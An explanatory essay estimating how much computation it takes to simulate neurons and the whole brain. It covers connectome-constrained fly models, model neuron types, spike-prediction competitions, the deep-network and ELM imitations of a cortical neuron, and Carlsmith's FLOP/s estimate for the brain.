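A connectome is a map of the neurons in part of a nervous system and the synapses between them. It rules out models with the wrong connections, but it doesn't show everything about how the neurons and synapses behave.

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues tested how much a connectome can predict when combined with knowledge of a circuit's task. They built a model of the fruit fly's motion-detecting pathways with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and 1,513,231 connections. Neurons of the same type had the same properties, and the number of synapses between two neurons determined the relative strength of their connection. This left 734 unknown parameters, compared with more than a million without the connectome.

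Lappalainen and colleagues then trained the model 50 times, from different starting values, to detect motion in film clips. They trained it without recordings from flies, then compared the resulting models' neurons with the results of 26 published studies. The median prediction across the models was correct for all 32 cell types known to respond more strongly either to light or to dark. The models also correctly predicted which cells are known to detect motion.

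The wiring and the task did not always determine the mechanism, though. In real flies, a cell type called T4c responds to bright edges moving upwards. T4c also preferred upward motion in one group of models, but it preferred downward motion in another and had no preference in a third. The three groups had almost the same average error on the task (5.297, 5.316 and 5.357). The upward and downward groups also differed in two of the cell types that provide input to T4c. In the upward models, Mi4 preferred light and Mi9 preferred dark, as in real flies, while in the downward models these preferences were reversed.

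One extra measurement solves this problem. Keeping only the models in which T4c prefers upward motion also gives the right answer for Mi4 and Mi9. This is an encouraging sign that measurements can narrow down the mechanism, at least at the level of detail that Lappalainen and colleagues chose. They gave most neurons a single voltage and left out electrical synapses and neuromodulators. Their success shows that a simplified model can predict a good deal, but not that a more detailed one would be wrong.

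Both the wiring and the training mattered. Models with the right connections but random values for the unknown numbers could predict preferences for light or dark, but not for direction. Trained models that had the connections between cell types but not between individual neurons also predicted activity poorly.

Sparse wiring may have helped, because fewer connections leave fewer unknown strengths. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this on artificial networks that recognised handwritten digits. They gave a second network the same connections as the first, but not their strengths, and trained it on the same task. The median correlation between the activity of matching units was 0.85 when each network had 10% of the possible connections, and 0.38 when each had 80%. When they also gave the second network rough estimates of the strengths, the correlation exceeded 0.9 however dense the wiring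 was.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, developed a theory of this kind of test. A "student" network must learn to reproduce the activity of a "teacher" network that has the same connections but different settings for its neurons and synapses. They found that the connections and the task are often not enough to determine how the network behaves. According to a summary on the seminar site World Wide (2024), recordings from a small subset of neurons can remove the ambiguity, and the theory can help researchers choose which neurons to record.

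Researchers can also draw different conclusions from the same connectome. Some have treated the fly's brain as a graph and found short paths between almost any two neurons, which could mean that signals spread through the whole brain. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (2024) instead used the connectome to model how activity changes over time. In this model, small groups of neurons acted almost independently, so stimulating one had little effect outside it. Both descriptions of the wiring can be accurate, but they suggest different results if someone stimulates a few neurons and records the rest.

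How much the exact wiring matters may depend on what a researcher wants to predict. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) reports that in a model of the fly larva, the number and strength of each neuron's connections govern the overall response, while the exact wiring governs both how inputs travel through the network and the patterns of activity in the mushroom body, a centre for learning.

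For larger brains, both the wiring and the recordings are incomplete. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) found that no method had recorded single spikes from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. It also notes that recordings of undisturbed activity often don't determine a model's settings, and recommends experiments that stimulate or silence particular neurons. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* (2026) supports this advice. Ordinary recurrent networks fitted to recordings were poor at predicting what happened when experimenters used light to control neurons, while networks with certain more realistic features, such as separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons, did better.

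### Whether different mechanisms need different amounts of computation

Many of the differences in this section don't change the number of operations a simulation needs. Every lobster circuit that Prinz and colleagues simulated has three neurons with eight currents each and up to seven synapses. Changing a conductance from 3 to 100 changes a number in the program without adding any steps, so all 452,516 successful circuits need about the same number of operations, unless the program skips synapses of zero strength. The 50 fly models also match one another. At one multiplication and one addition per connection, each model needs about three million operations per time step for its connections, whether its T4c cells respond most to upward or downward motion.

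The way a modeller represents the lobster's circuit affects the amount of computation more. The real circuit has nine to twelve neurons and the model has three, so modelling each neuron separately would roughly triple or quadruple the computation. Using the simpler model neurons with 15 parameters per circuit would reduce it, because each has one equation instead of separate calculations for eight currents.

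The rats' mechanisms might need different amounts of computation, but the difference is probably small. Pagan and colleagues show that a network can select the relevant feature by changing its inputs even if its connections have the simplest possible structure, known as rank 1. A network that changes its dynamics needs at least rank 2. For *N* neurons, a program that uses this structure can calculate the effect of all the connections with about 2*N* multiplications per time step at rank 1 and 4*N* at rank 2. With 1,000 neurons, that is about 2,000 or 4,000 multiplications. A program that calculates each possible connection separately needs a million for either mechanism.

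Networks with nearly the same mechanism, by contrast, can need very different amounts of computation. Maheswaranathan and colleagues' networks ranged from 64 to 256 units. In the simplest design, each of the *N* units receives input from all *N*, so the recurrent connections take *N*² multiplications per time step. The most complicated design, long short-term memory, has four sets of these connections. The smallest networks of the simplest design therefore need 4,096 multiplications per time step, and the largest long short-term memory networks need 262,144, or 64 times as many, even though most of the networks remember three values with the same arrangement of fixed points. An ordinary program could do this task by checking the three inputs at each step and replacing the corresponding stored value whenever an input is non-zero.

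None of these studies was designed to compare how much computation different circuits require, and most compared circuits built from similar parts, whereas Eliasmith's choice is between extra neurons and more complicated dendrites. But when animals differ only in the strengths of their synapses and channels, as the lobsters do in Prinz and colleagues' model, estimating computing power does not require knowing which animal's settings are typical.

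## How well models of different complexity fit recordings

The lobster and fly simulations varied the settings of one kind of model neuron, but choosing a different kind of model changes the amount of computation far more. Simulating one neuron takes about 5,000 FLOP/s with a simple model and about 20 billion FLOP/s with the most computationally demanding one discussed in this section, a factor of four million. Recordings could narrow that range by showing that simple models fail, or that they already predict a neuron's spikes about as well as any model could.

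### Five kinds of model neuron

The simplest model neuron adds up its weighted inputs and fires if the total reaches a threshold, *θ*:

*y* = 1 if Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ ≥ *θ*, and 0 otherwise

Here *x*ᵢ is 1 if a spike has just arrived at synapse *i* and 0 if not, *w*ᵢ is the synaptic weight and *y* is the output. With 1,000 synapses, a program that multiplies every input by its weight and adds the results needs about 2,000 operations per update, or 2 million FLOP/s if it updates the neuron every millisecond. Doing one addition per spike, as in the earlier example, takes only 1,000 FLOP/s. The model has no memory, so a spike that arrived two milliseconds ago doesn't affect the output.

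The leaky integrate-and-fire model gives the neuron a membrane potential, *V*, that decays over time:

d*V*/d*t* = *I* + *a* − *bV*

*I* is the input current, and *a* and *b* are constants. When *V* reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and *V* returns to a fixed value. If *b* is 0.05 per millisecond, the effect of a brief input shrinks by about 5% every millisecond. In *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?*, Izhikevich (2004) counted the operations needed to run this model and ten others. One update takes four arithmetic operations and a comparison with the threshold, so updating the neuron every millisecond takes about 5,000 FLOP/s.

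Izhikevich's own model has two equations:

d*V*/d*t* = 0.04*V*² + 5*V* + 140 − *u* + *I*

d*u*/d*t* = *a*(*bV* − *u*)

The variable *u* represents the channels that pull the voltage back down after it rises. When *V* reaches 30 millivolts, the program resets it to *c* and adds *d* to *u*. By changing *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, a modeller can make the neuron fire steadily, fire in bursts, slow down during a long stimulus, or fire when inhibition stops. The model takes 13 operations per millisecond.

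The Hodgkin-Huxley model, from 1952, describes the ion channels themselves:

*C* d*V*/d*t* = *I* − *g*_Na *m*³*h*(*V* − *E*_Na) − *g*_K *n*⁴(*V* − *E*_K) − *g*_L(*V* − *E*_L)

The last three terms are the sodium, potassium and leak currents. Each *g* is a maximum conductance, each *E* is the voltage at which that current stops, and *C* is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The variables *m*, *h* and *n* describe how far the channels' gates are open, and each has its own equation, such as d*n*/d*t* = *α*(*V*)(1 − *n*) − *β*(*V*)*n*. Here *α* is the rate at which closed gates open and *β* is the rate at which open gates close. Simulating the shape of each spike requires short time steps, so Izhikevich used steps of 0.1 milliseconds, each taking 120 operations.

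All four of these models treat the neuron as a single point. A multi-compartment model divides the cell body and dendrites into short pieces, each with its own voltage:

*C*ⱼ d*V*ⱼ/d*t* = *I*ⱼ + Σₖ *g*ⱼₖ(*V*ₖ − *V*ⱼ)

*I*ⱼ is the total current through the channels and synapses of piece *j*, and the sum is the current flowing in from neighbouring pieces. A model with 600 pieces takes 720 million FLOP/s if each piece needs as much computation as a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron.

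| Model | Operations per simulated millisecond | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 5 | 5,000 |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 13,000 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 1,200 | 1.2 million |
| 600 compartments at the Hodgkin-Huxley price | 720,000 | 720 million |

These figures leave out the computation needed to add up the synaptic inputs, and they depend on how accurately the program solves the equations. According to *On the accuracy and computational cost of spiking neuron implementation* (Valadez-Godínez, Sossa and Santiago-Montero, 2020), modellers have widely accepted that the Hodgkin-Huxley model needs a prohibitive amount of computation and that Izhikevich's is as efficient as leaky integrate-and-fire. But in *On the capabilities and computational costs of neuron models*, Skocik and Long found that the Izhikevich and Hodgkin-Huxley models need about the same amount of computation when the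 time steps are short enough for accurate solutions. Leaky integrate-and-fire still needed the least. The roughly ninetyfold gap between the Izhikevich and Hodgkin-Huxley models in the table therefore depends on how much numerical error a modeller will accept.

Izhikevich compared the models on 20 features of real neurons' behaviour, such as bursting. The leaky integrate-and-fire model reproduces only a few of them, and he called it "one of the worst models to use in simulations" unless the aim is mathematical analysis. He recommended Hodgkin-Huxley models for studying how behaviour depends on measurable properties of the cell, and his own model for large networks in which spike timing matters. But a model that can produce many firing patterns won't necessarily be the best at predicting when a particular neuron fires.

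### Spike-prediction competitions

Neuroscientists used competitions in 2007, 2008 and 2009 to test how well models of different complexity fit recordings. Until then, modellers had mostly used their own data and their own preferred measure of success, as the announcement *Quantitative Single-Neuron Modeling* explains. The 2009 competition offered four experiments, in which entrants were given the input to each neuron and part of its recorded output.

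The winning models were fairly simple. *The quantitative single-neuron modeling competition* reports that in the first two years, the best predictions came from leaky integrate-and-fire models with a second variable. This variable might, for example, make the neuron less responsive after it fires or temporarily raise its threshold. Such additions add little computation. Izhikevich counts 10 operations per millisecond for integrate-and-fire with adaptation.

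A spike threshold that changes with the stimulus can improve a model's fit considerably. *A stimulus-dependent spike threshold is an optimal neural coder* compares two models with recordings from a rat's cortical neuron, using a score where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. A plain leaky integrate-and-fire model scored 0.12, and a model with a changing threshold scored 0.38.

Even a perfect model of a neuron's response to its input could not score 1 against most recordings, because a neuron given the same current twice does not fire at exactly the same times. The best score a model can reasonably be expected to reach is called the noise ceiling, and researchers estimate it by comparing the neuron with itself. *Experimentally Verified Parameter Sets for Modelling Heterogeneous Neocortical Pyramidal-Cell Populations* gives this formula for the score:

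Γ = (*K* − 2*f*Δ*N*₁) / [½(*N*₁ + *N*₂)(1 − 2*f*Δ)]

*N*₁ and *N*₂ are the numbers of spikes in the recording and the prediction, and *K* is the number of spikes that coincide within a time Δ. The term 2*f*Δ*N*₁ is the number of coincidences expected by chance if the neuron fires at rate *f*.

Suppose a neuron fires 100 times in ten seconds, a model also predicts 100 spikes, and Δ is 5 milliseconds. Chance alone would give 10 coincidences. If 64 spikes coincide, Γ is (64 − 10)/(100 × 0.9), or 0.6. If the experimenter then repeats the same input and 82 of the neuron's spikes coincide with those in the first recording, the neuron scores 0.8 against itself. The model has therefore reached 0.6/0.8, or 75%, of the ceiling. The researchers who used this formula discarded the 13% of cells that scored below 0.75 against themselves, so their results describe only the more reliable neurons.

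Carlsmith collected results from many such studies, including Gerstner and Naud (2009). Their paper, *How Good Are Neuron Models?*, reports that an integrate-and-fire model with a moving threshold predicted 59.6% of the spikes of a pyramidal cell (the main excitatory type in the cortex) and 81.6% of those of an inhibitory cell. It also reports that a threshold model predicted 90.5% of the activity of a neuron in the visual pathway of a living animal.

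*Parameter estimation of neuron models using in-vitro and in-vivo electrophysiological data* fitted an integrate-and-fire model to 110 sets of recordings from living animals. Many of the fits came close to the neurons' reliability, which is how well a neuron's responses to the same input agree with one another. Reliability isn't a strict limit on fit, because a model can sometimes agree with each noisy recording better than the recordings agree with one another.

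According to Mapping Ignorance's *How good are neuron models?* (2013), nobody entered a Hodgkin-Huxley model in the competition, possibly because such models can have tens of parameters and are hard to fit. The competition therefore did not show that simple models beat detailed ones, but its results do suggest that many details of the ion channels are unnecessary for predicting spikes under the conditions tested. Carlsmith's table includes a similar result from 2005, in which an integrate-and-fire model with two equations predicted 96% of the spikes of a more detailed simulated neuron to within two milliseconds.

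These tests covered narrow conditions, though. Experimenters usually inject current into the cell body of a neuron in a slice of tissue, which bypasses any processing in the dendrites. *Spike-timing prediction in cortical neurons with active dendrites* partly addresses this with experiments that also inject current into a main dendrite. A two-compartment model reached 72% of the noise ceiling, close to the 76% other models had reached with current injected only into the cell body. But neither method reproduces the input a neuron's synapses receive in a living brain.

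It is also unclear how accurate a prediction has to be. Errors of a few milliseconds don't matter if other neurons respond only to the average rate of firing, but they might if those neurons respond to exact timing. Neuroscientists still disagree about when each is true. The neuroscientist Stephen Baccus pointed out to Carlsmith that standard measures of fit don't account for how important a model's errors are. For example, a model of the visual system could score well and still fail to detect a tiger in the bushes.

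### How much computation dendrites add

Some channels in dendrites open at particular voltages, so two inputs arriving close together on one branch can have more effect than the sum of their separate effects. In a 2003 study that Carlsmith lists, a weighted sum of inputs explained 82% of the variation in a detailed simulated neuron's response, while a network with an extra layer representing the branches explained 94%.

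Dario Amodei, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested why dendrites might not add much computation. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs and ten branches. Each branch adds up 100 inputs and applies a nonlinear function to the total, and the cell body then does the same with the ten results. At one FLOP per addition and ten per nonlinear function, an update takes 1,120 FLOPs, compared with 1,010 without the branches. Because dendrites divide like a tree, a neuron can't have more of these functions than inputs, which limits the increase to about elevenfold. Several experts found this kind of argument plausible, but the neuroscientist Shaul Druckmann was sceptical.

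The argument depends on the program already updating every synapse at every time step. If the program instead does one addition each time a spike arrives, 1,000 synapses that each receive one spike a second require an average of one FLOP per millisecond. Updating 100 branches every millisecond, at ten FLOPs each, then increases the computation needed for the neuron about a thousandfold. Carlsmith thought the program might be able to update the branches less often. He considered dendrites probably the largest source of uncertainty about how much computation it takes to model when a neuron fires.

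### A deep network that imitates one neuron

One study suggested that modeling a neuron takes much more computation. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) tested how large an artificial network had to be to imitate a cortical neuron. Their target was a multi-compartment simulation of a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex, with 12 types of ion channel in each piece of dendrite, rather than recordings from a real cell. The simulation let them control the input at every synapse and generate as much data as they needed.

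The first test of the method used a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses. A network with a single hidden unit, which combined the previous 80 milliseconds of input, was enough to reproduce the neuron's behaviour, so the method can show when a neuron is simple. The network's weights also showed how quickly the neuron's voltage decayed.

The layer 5 cell was much harder to fit. It had 1,278 inputs, to which the researchers sent random spikes at rates that varied over time. At each millisecond, the network had to predict the voltage at the cell body and whether the cell would fire. Ordinary networks, in which every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next, fit poorly in every arrangement the researchers tried. A temporal convolutional network, which applies the same set of filters at every moment and passes the results through further layers of filters, fit well, but it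 needed seven layers of 128 channels each.

This network explained 94.6% of the variation in voltage and predicted spikes with an AUC of 0.9911. The AUC is the probability that the network gives a higher rating to a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike than to a randomly chosen one without. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

An AUC of 0.99 is less impressive than it sounds, because spikes are rare. Suppose a cell fires once a second and a network wrongly predicts a spike in 0.2% of the other milliseconds. The network will give about two false alarms for every real spike, although some of these may be real spikes predicted a millisecond early or late.

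Beniaguev and colleagues then removed NMDA receptors from the simulated cell. These channels open in response to the neurotransmitter glutamate, but pass much more current when the voltage around them is already raised, so the effect of one synapse depends on whether nearby synapses are active. The effect also lasts for tens of milliseconds. Without these receptors, an ordinary network with one hidden layer of 128 units was enough to reproduce the cell's output, with an AUC of 0.9913. The single hidden unit that had been enough for the integrate-and-fire neuron still failed, so other features of the cell also contribute to its complexity.

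The researchers also studied one dendritic branch with nine NMDA synapses. A network with four hidden units could predict the branch's effect on the cell body. One of the four units responded most strongly when inputs arrived in order from the far end of the branch towards the cell body. The network was trained on random inputs, but it also predicted the effect of regular sequences very accurately. This is better evidence for the model than accurate predictions on more random inputs, because a network that had only learned the peculiarities of its training data should fail on regular sequences.

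Carlsmith estimated how much computation the seven-layer network needs. The first layer takes 1,278 × 35 × 128 multiplications each millisecond, where 35 is the number of time steps each filter covers. The other six layers take 128 × 35 × 128 each. The total is about 9.2 million multiplications per millisecond, or roughly 10 billion per second. Each multiplication comes with an addition, so the network needs about 20 billion FLOP/s. If every neuron needed that much, a whole brain would need about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

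The network may not use less arithmetic than the simulation it imitates. The simulated cell has one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse on each piece of dendrite, which implies 639 pieces. If each piece took as much computation as a Hodgkin-Huxley model, the simulation would need about 770 million FLOP/s, and its extra channels and shorter time steps could multiply that several times. Beniaguev and colleagues report that the network ran several orders of magnitude faster than the simulation, but running time is a poor guide to the number of operations because computers can perform a neural network's large, regular multiplications very efficiently.

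*Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, which later appeared in *Neuron* (2021), concluded that cortical networks may be "deeper" and more powerful than a map of their connections suggests. But it called the size of its artificial network an upper bound, because a smaller one might work as well and the training method might have missed it. The researchers released their data so that others could look for a smaller network.

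### The same neuron for a thousandth of the price

Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, found much smaller networks using the same data. They suspected that the seven-layer network was so large because its design did not suit the problem. It has no memory, so it has to work out the neuron's current state afresh from a long stretch of past input. Their model, called ELM, keeps about 20 memory values that decay at different rates. Each one changes according to the rule:

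*m*ₜ = *κm*ₜ₋₁ + *λ*(1 − *κ*)Δ*m*ₜ

Here *κ* is the fraction of the old value that remains after one time step, and *λ* controls the size of the updates. A small network with one hidden layer calculates Δ*m*ₜ from the latest synaptic input and the existing memory values. A weighted sum of the memory values then predicts the voltage and the spikes.

The first version of ELM needed about 53,000 parameters (adjustable numbers) to reach an AUC of 0.991. A second version, Branch-ELM, adds up the inputs on each of 45 branches and passes only the totals to the small network. This version needed 8,104 parameters, and a smaller variant needed 5,329.

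Each parameter requires roughly one multiplication and one addition per one-millisecond time step, so the 8,104-parameter model needs about 8,104 × 2 × 1,000, or 16 million FLOP/s. Updating the decaying trace of recent input at each of the model's 4,500 synapses could add another 9 million. The table also assumes two operations per parameter for the other models.

| Model of the simulated cell | Parameters | AUC for spikes | Approximate FLOP/s |
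|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer convolutional network | 10 million | 0.991 | 20 billion |
| Long short-term memory network | 266,000 | at least 0.991 | 530 million |
| ELM | 53,000 | at least 0.991 | 110 million |
| Branch-ELM | 8,104 | above 0.991 | 16 million |
| Smallest Branch-ELM | 5,329 | 0.9915 | 11 million |
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 1,280 | 0.912 | 2.6 million |

Branch-ELM needs roughly a thousandth as much computation as the convolutional network and fits at least as well. Both models imitate the same simulated neuron, so neither model's operation count can be the number of operations that the neuron "performs". Each count is an upper bound on what is needed to imitate the neuron, and the next design may lower the bound again. Carlsmith had already warned against treating the computation needed to predict something as a measure of its abilities. For example, a hurricane can't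 do what a supercomputer does, even though it may take a supercomputer to predict one.

The figure for leaky integrate-and-fire is high because the program processes all 1,278 inputs every millisecond. If it instead did one addition per spike, and each synapse received one spike a second, the model would need only about 6,300 FLOP/s.

The bound also depends on the required accuracy. The standard of 0.991 came from Beniaguev and colleagues' result, and Spieler and colleagues acknowledge that the model size needed depends on what counts as a good enough fit. Nobody knows whether a brain would work worse if its neurons were replaced with models that scored 0.98, or even 0.91.

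Neither study establishes that 16 million FLOP/s is enough for a real neuron. Both networks imitate a simulation, and Druckmann doubted that such simulations capture everything a neuron does. The random inputs may also differ from those in a working brain, and the synaptic weights stayed fixed, whereas an animal's change as it learns. But if the simulation is an adequate model of the cell, reproducing the cell's firing does not require 20 billion FLOP/s.

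### What the imitations reveal about mechanism

The convolutional network and the ELM predict the simulated neuron's spikes about equally well, but they work differently. The convolutional network passes a stretch of past input through seven layers, while the ELM updates a small memory. We know the simulated neuron's real mechanism, because Beniaguev and colleagues' target was a set of equations for ion channels and currents, and neither network resembles those equations. Spieler and colleagues say that the ELM cannot explain a neuron's mechanisms the way a biophysical simulation does.

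Removing parts of a model can still show what its predictions depend on. When Spieler and colleagues removed the hidden layer of ELM's small network, the predictions became much worse, which suggests that the neuron does not simply add up its inputs. Predictions also got worse when the model had too few memory values, or when all of them decayed too quickly. Branch-ELM worked only if neighbouring synapses shared a branch, as they did in the simulated cell. But the first version of ELM has no branches and predicts just as well with more parameters. Branch-ELM's good fit therefore shows that a modeller who knows about branches can use a smaller model, but it does not prove that a model needs them.

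Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing a neuron's abilities more directly by training a real one on a task that a seven-layer network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Paul Christiano told Carlsmith that he was very sceptical that a single neuron could do this. Spieler and colleagues trained a single ELM neuron to add two spoken digits, but it had 186,000 parameters, far more than they needed to imitate the cell, and they used a training algorithm that biologists do not think real neurons use. They therefore warn against drawing conclusions about what a biological neuron can learn.

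*The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) puts ELM neurons into networks and separately varies the number of neurons and the number of memory values in each one, while keeping the number of synapses per neuron fixed. As the title indicates, the benefit of matching each neuron's connections to the structure of the sensory input depends on how complex the neurons are. This is relevant to Eliasmith's choice, when he modelled attention, between using more neurons and giving each one more complicated dendrites. If a network can trade one for the other, the computation needed to simulate a single neuron is a poor guide to the computation needed to simulate the network.

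### Networks that predict the visual cortex

Different models of whole brain areas have also matched recordings about equally well. These models use weighted sums of an artificial network's units to predict the brain's responses to pictures. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well, After Training and Fitting* (Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2021) compared nine networks of different designs with scans of the inferior temporal cortex, an area that helps people recognise objects, taken while people looked at 62 pictures of objects. Networks trained to recognise objects matched the scans better than untrained ones, and adjusting the weight given to each network's features improved the match further. After both steps, all nine designs performed about equally well.

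One explanation, based on Cao and Yamins's contravariance principle, is that the networks may have converged on solutions that the brain shares. The advantage of trained networks over untrained ones supports this. Storrs and colleagues also thought that the networks' differences mattered less than their shared structure of many layers of filters, each covering a small part of the picture.

The other explanation is that the test is too weak to tell the networks apart. Fitting the weights helps each network match the brain, which may hide differences between the networks. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, checked this by replacing the brain with an artificial network whose design they knew and testing whether standard comparisons would pick out that design from several candidates. The results varied, and depended partly on factors unrelated to the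 design, such as which pictures they used.

Both explanations may be partly right. The networks could share the features that matter for predicting average responses to photographs but calculate those features differently. Pictures on which the networks disagree would be a better test than more pictures of the same kind. Networks that predict responses equally well don't necessarily need the same amount of computation. To classify one picture, the well-known image network AlexNet needs about 0.7 billion multiplications, while VGG-16 needs about 15 billion.

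Much larger sets of recordings are now available for mice. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Model of Neural Activity Predicts Response to New Stimulus Types*, trained a network on the responses of neurons in the visual cortex of several mice as they watched natural videos. The network also predicted responses to kinds of stimulus absent from its training data, such as moving dots, and needed little extra data to predict the responses of neurons in a new mouse. The researchers could also use what the network had learned about each neuron's responses to predict that neuron's anatomical type and some of its connections.

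This is stronger evidence than a good fit to more videos would be, because the researchers did not train the network on anatomy. It suggests that the network's description of each neuron reflects something real about that neuron's place in the circuit. But two networks could describe the neurons' responses equally well and calculate them in different steps, as the two imitations of the layer 5 cell do. Experiments that switch neurons on or off can distinguish such models if the models predict different effects. A model that predicts neurons' responses to a video may still wrongly predict the effect of silencing a few of them, as ordinary networks did in the experiments that used light to control neurons.

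## Operation counts for the whole brain at different levels of detail

An estimate for the whole brain multiplies the operation count for one model neuron by about 100 billion neurons, then adds the operations needed for whatever the model leaves out, such as learning. Carlsmith made his mechanistic estimate this way. He reasoned that a process inside a cell can affect the brain's performance only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells, so a program that reproduces those signals can ignore the rest of the cell's chemistry.

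### The estimate line by line

Carlsmith starts with 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving an average of 0.1 to 1 spike per second. Multiplying these gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes through synapses per second.

Many earlier estimates used a rate of 100 spikes per second for each neuron. Some neurons can fire that fast, but the brain doesn't have enough energy for all of them to do so. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003, from the energy that a spike uses, that neurons in the cortex fire an average of 0.16 times a second. Even when he chose every assumption to lower the energy used per spike, he got only 0.94. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Rates estimated from recordings tend to be higher, possibly because experimenters are more likely to find the active cells. Carlsmith thinks an average of 10 is possible, which would raise the top of his synaptic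 estimate tenfold.

Carlsmith then allows 1 to 100 FLOPs for each spike through a synapse. One FLOP covers adding the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's membrane potential. A hundred would also cover the opening and closing of the synapse's channels, for which the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOPs, and leave some room for other complications. Published estimates of the precision of synaptic weights and membrane potentials range from under one bit to about seven, so Carlsmith guesses that the operations could use 8-bit numbers instead of standard 32-bit floating-point numbers.

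In the low estimate for firing decisions, each neuron performs one operation every 10 milliseconds, as a simple unit in an artificial network might. In the high estimate, each is modeled as a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron. Synapses outnumber neurons by at least a thousand to one, but the totals for synapses and firing decisions are about equal because the program updates neurons at every time step and synapses only when a spike arrives.

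Learning is harder to budget for, because neuroscientists have no agreed model of it. Carlsmith looked at what several candidates would cost:

- In a Hebbian rule, a synapse strengthens or weakens according to the activity of the neurons on both sides of it. One update takes perhaps three to five FLOPs.
- Gradient descent, the usual way of training artificial networks, works backwards through the network to find how each connection contributed to an error. This takes about as much computation as running the network forwards, so it roughly doubles the total.
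- Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi proposed a synapse with several variables that change at different speeds, which helps to stop new memories from overwriting old ones. It might multiply the cost by 2 to 30, though Carlsmith is very unsure of this.
- Second-order methods also use the curvature of the error and would be far more expensive in a large network. Carlsmith had not heard anyone argue that the brain uses them.

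Some of the changes involved in learning are also rare. Over two weeks, adult mice gained and lost only 3–5% of their dendritic spines, the small bumps where many synapses form. For learning, Carlsmith allowed from less than 1 FLOP to 100 FLOPs each time a spike passes through a synapse. He added nothing for the brain's other signals, such as neuromodulators, because he thought they would make little difference to the total.

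| Line of the estimate | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes per second at each synapse | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOPs per spike through synapse | 1 | 100 |
| **Synaptic transmission (FLOP/s)** | **10¹³** | **10¹⁷** |
| Neurons | 10¹¹ | 10¹¹ |
| FLOP/s per neuron | 100 | 1 million |
| **Firing decisions (FLOP/s)** | **10¹³** | **10¹⁷** |
| FLOPs for learning per spike through synapse | below 1 | 100 |
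| **Learning (FLOP/s)** | **below 10¹³** | **10¹⁷** |
| **Total, rounded (FLOP/s)** | **10¹³** | **10¹⁷** |

The three subtotals are almost identical, but they do not confirm one another. Carlsmith began with one FLOP for each spike through a synapse and noticed that 100 FLOPs would cover most of the complications he knew about. He says his choices of "low" and "high" were neither principled nor fully independent.

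Sarpeshkar estimated in 2010 that the brain performs at least 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which is near the top of Carlsmith's range. He multiplied 240 trillion synapses by five spikes per second and about 50 FLOPs per spike, including ten for learning. The result is proportional to the firing rate, so one spike per second would give 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

### Changing one choice at a time

The first row of the next table gives the simplest version of the synaptic estimate, with one FLOP per spike. Each other row changes one assumption or uses a different kind of model. The operation counts per neuron come from the models fitted to single cells in the previous section.

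| Modelling choice | Calculation | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| One FLOP per spike through synapse | 10¹⁴–10¹⁵ × 0.1–1 | 10¹³–10¹⁵ |
| Ten spikes per second at each synapse | 10¹⁴–10¹⁵ × 10 | 10¹⁵–10¹⁶ |
| 100 FLOPs per spike | 10¹³–10¹⁵ × 100 | 10¹⁵–10¹⁷ |
| Every synapse updated each millisecond | 10¹⁴–10¹⁵ × 1,000 | 10¹⁷–10¹⁸ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley neurons | 10¹¹ × 1.2 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| A Branch-ELM for every neuron | 10¹¹ × 16 million | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ |
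| A seven-layer network for every neuron | 10¹¹ × 20 billion | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Populations of 1,000 neurons, with 100 connections each | 10⁸ × 100 × 100 updates | 10¹² |

Updating synapses every millisecond instead of at every spike multiplies the operation count by 1,000 to 10,000. Replacing Hodgkin-Huxley neurons with seven-layer networks multiplies it by about 17,000. By comparison, the number of synapses is uncertain by a factor of ten, as is the firing rate within Carlsmith's range.

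Whether synaptic operations are counted per spike or per millisecond depends partly on how the program is written. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 synapses, each receiving one spike a second, and the current from each spike shrinks by 5% every millisecond. A program that tracks each synapse separately needs a million multiplications per second. But if all the currents shrink at the same rate, the program can keep a single running total for the neuron, multiply it by 0.95 every millisecond and add a synaptic weight whenever a spike arrives. That takes 1,000 multiplications and 1,000 additions per second, and the neuron behaves identically. IBM's 2009 cortical simulator similarly updated neurons at every time step and synapses only when they received spikes.

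This shortcut works only when the effects of different synapses add up. It fails for NMDA receptors, whose current depends on the local voltage. A modeller who thinks these receptors matter may therefore have to compute many more updates, at least for each dendritic branch and perhaps for every synapse.

The figure of 2 × 10²¹ comes from treating every neuron as a layer 5 pyramidal cell, one of the largest types in the cortex. About 69 billion of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, which helps control movement, and most of these are tiny granule cells with comparatively few synapses. Using the seven-layer network only for the other 17 billion or so neurons would reduce the total to about 3 × 10²⁰. Using Branch-ELM for them instead would reduce it to about 3 × 10¹⁷, only slightly above the top of Carlsmith's range. Both totals exclude the cerebellum, which simpler models might simulate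 with relatively few operations.

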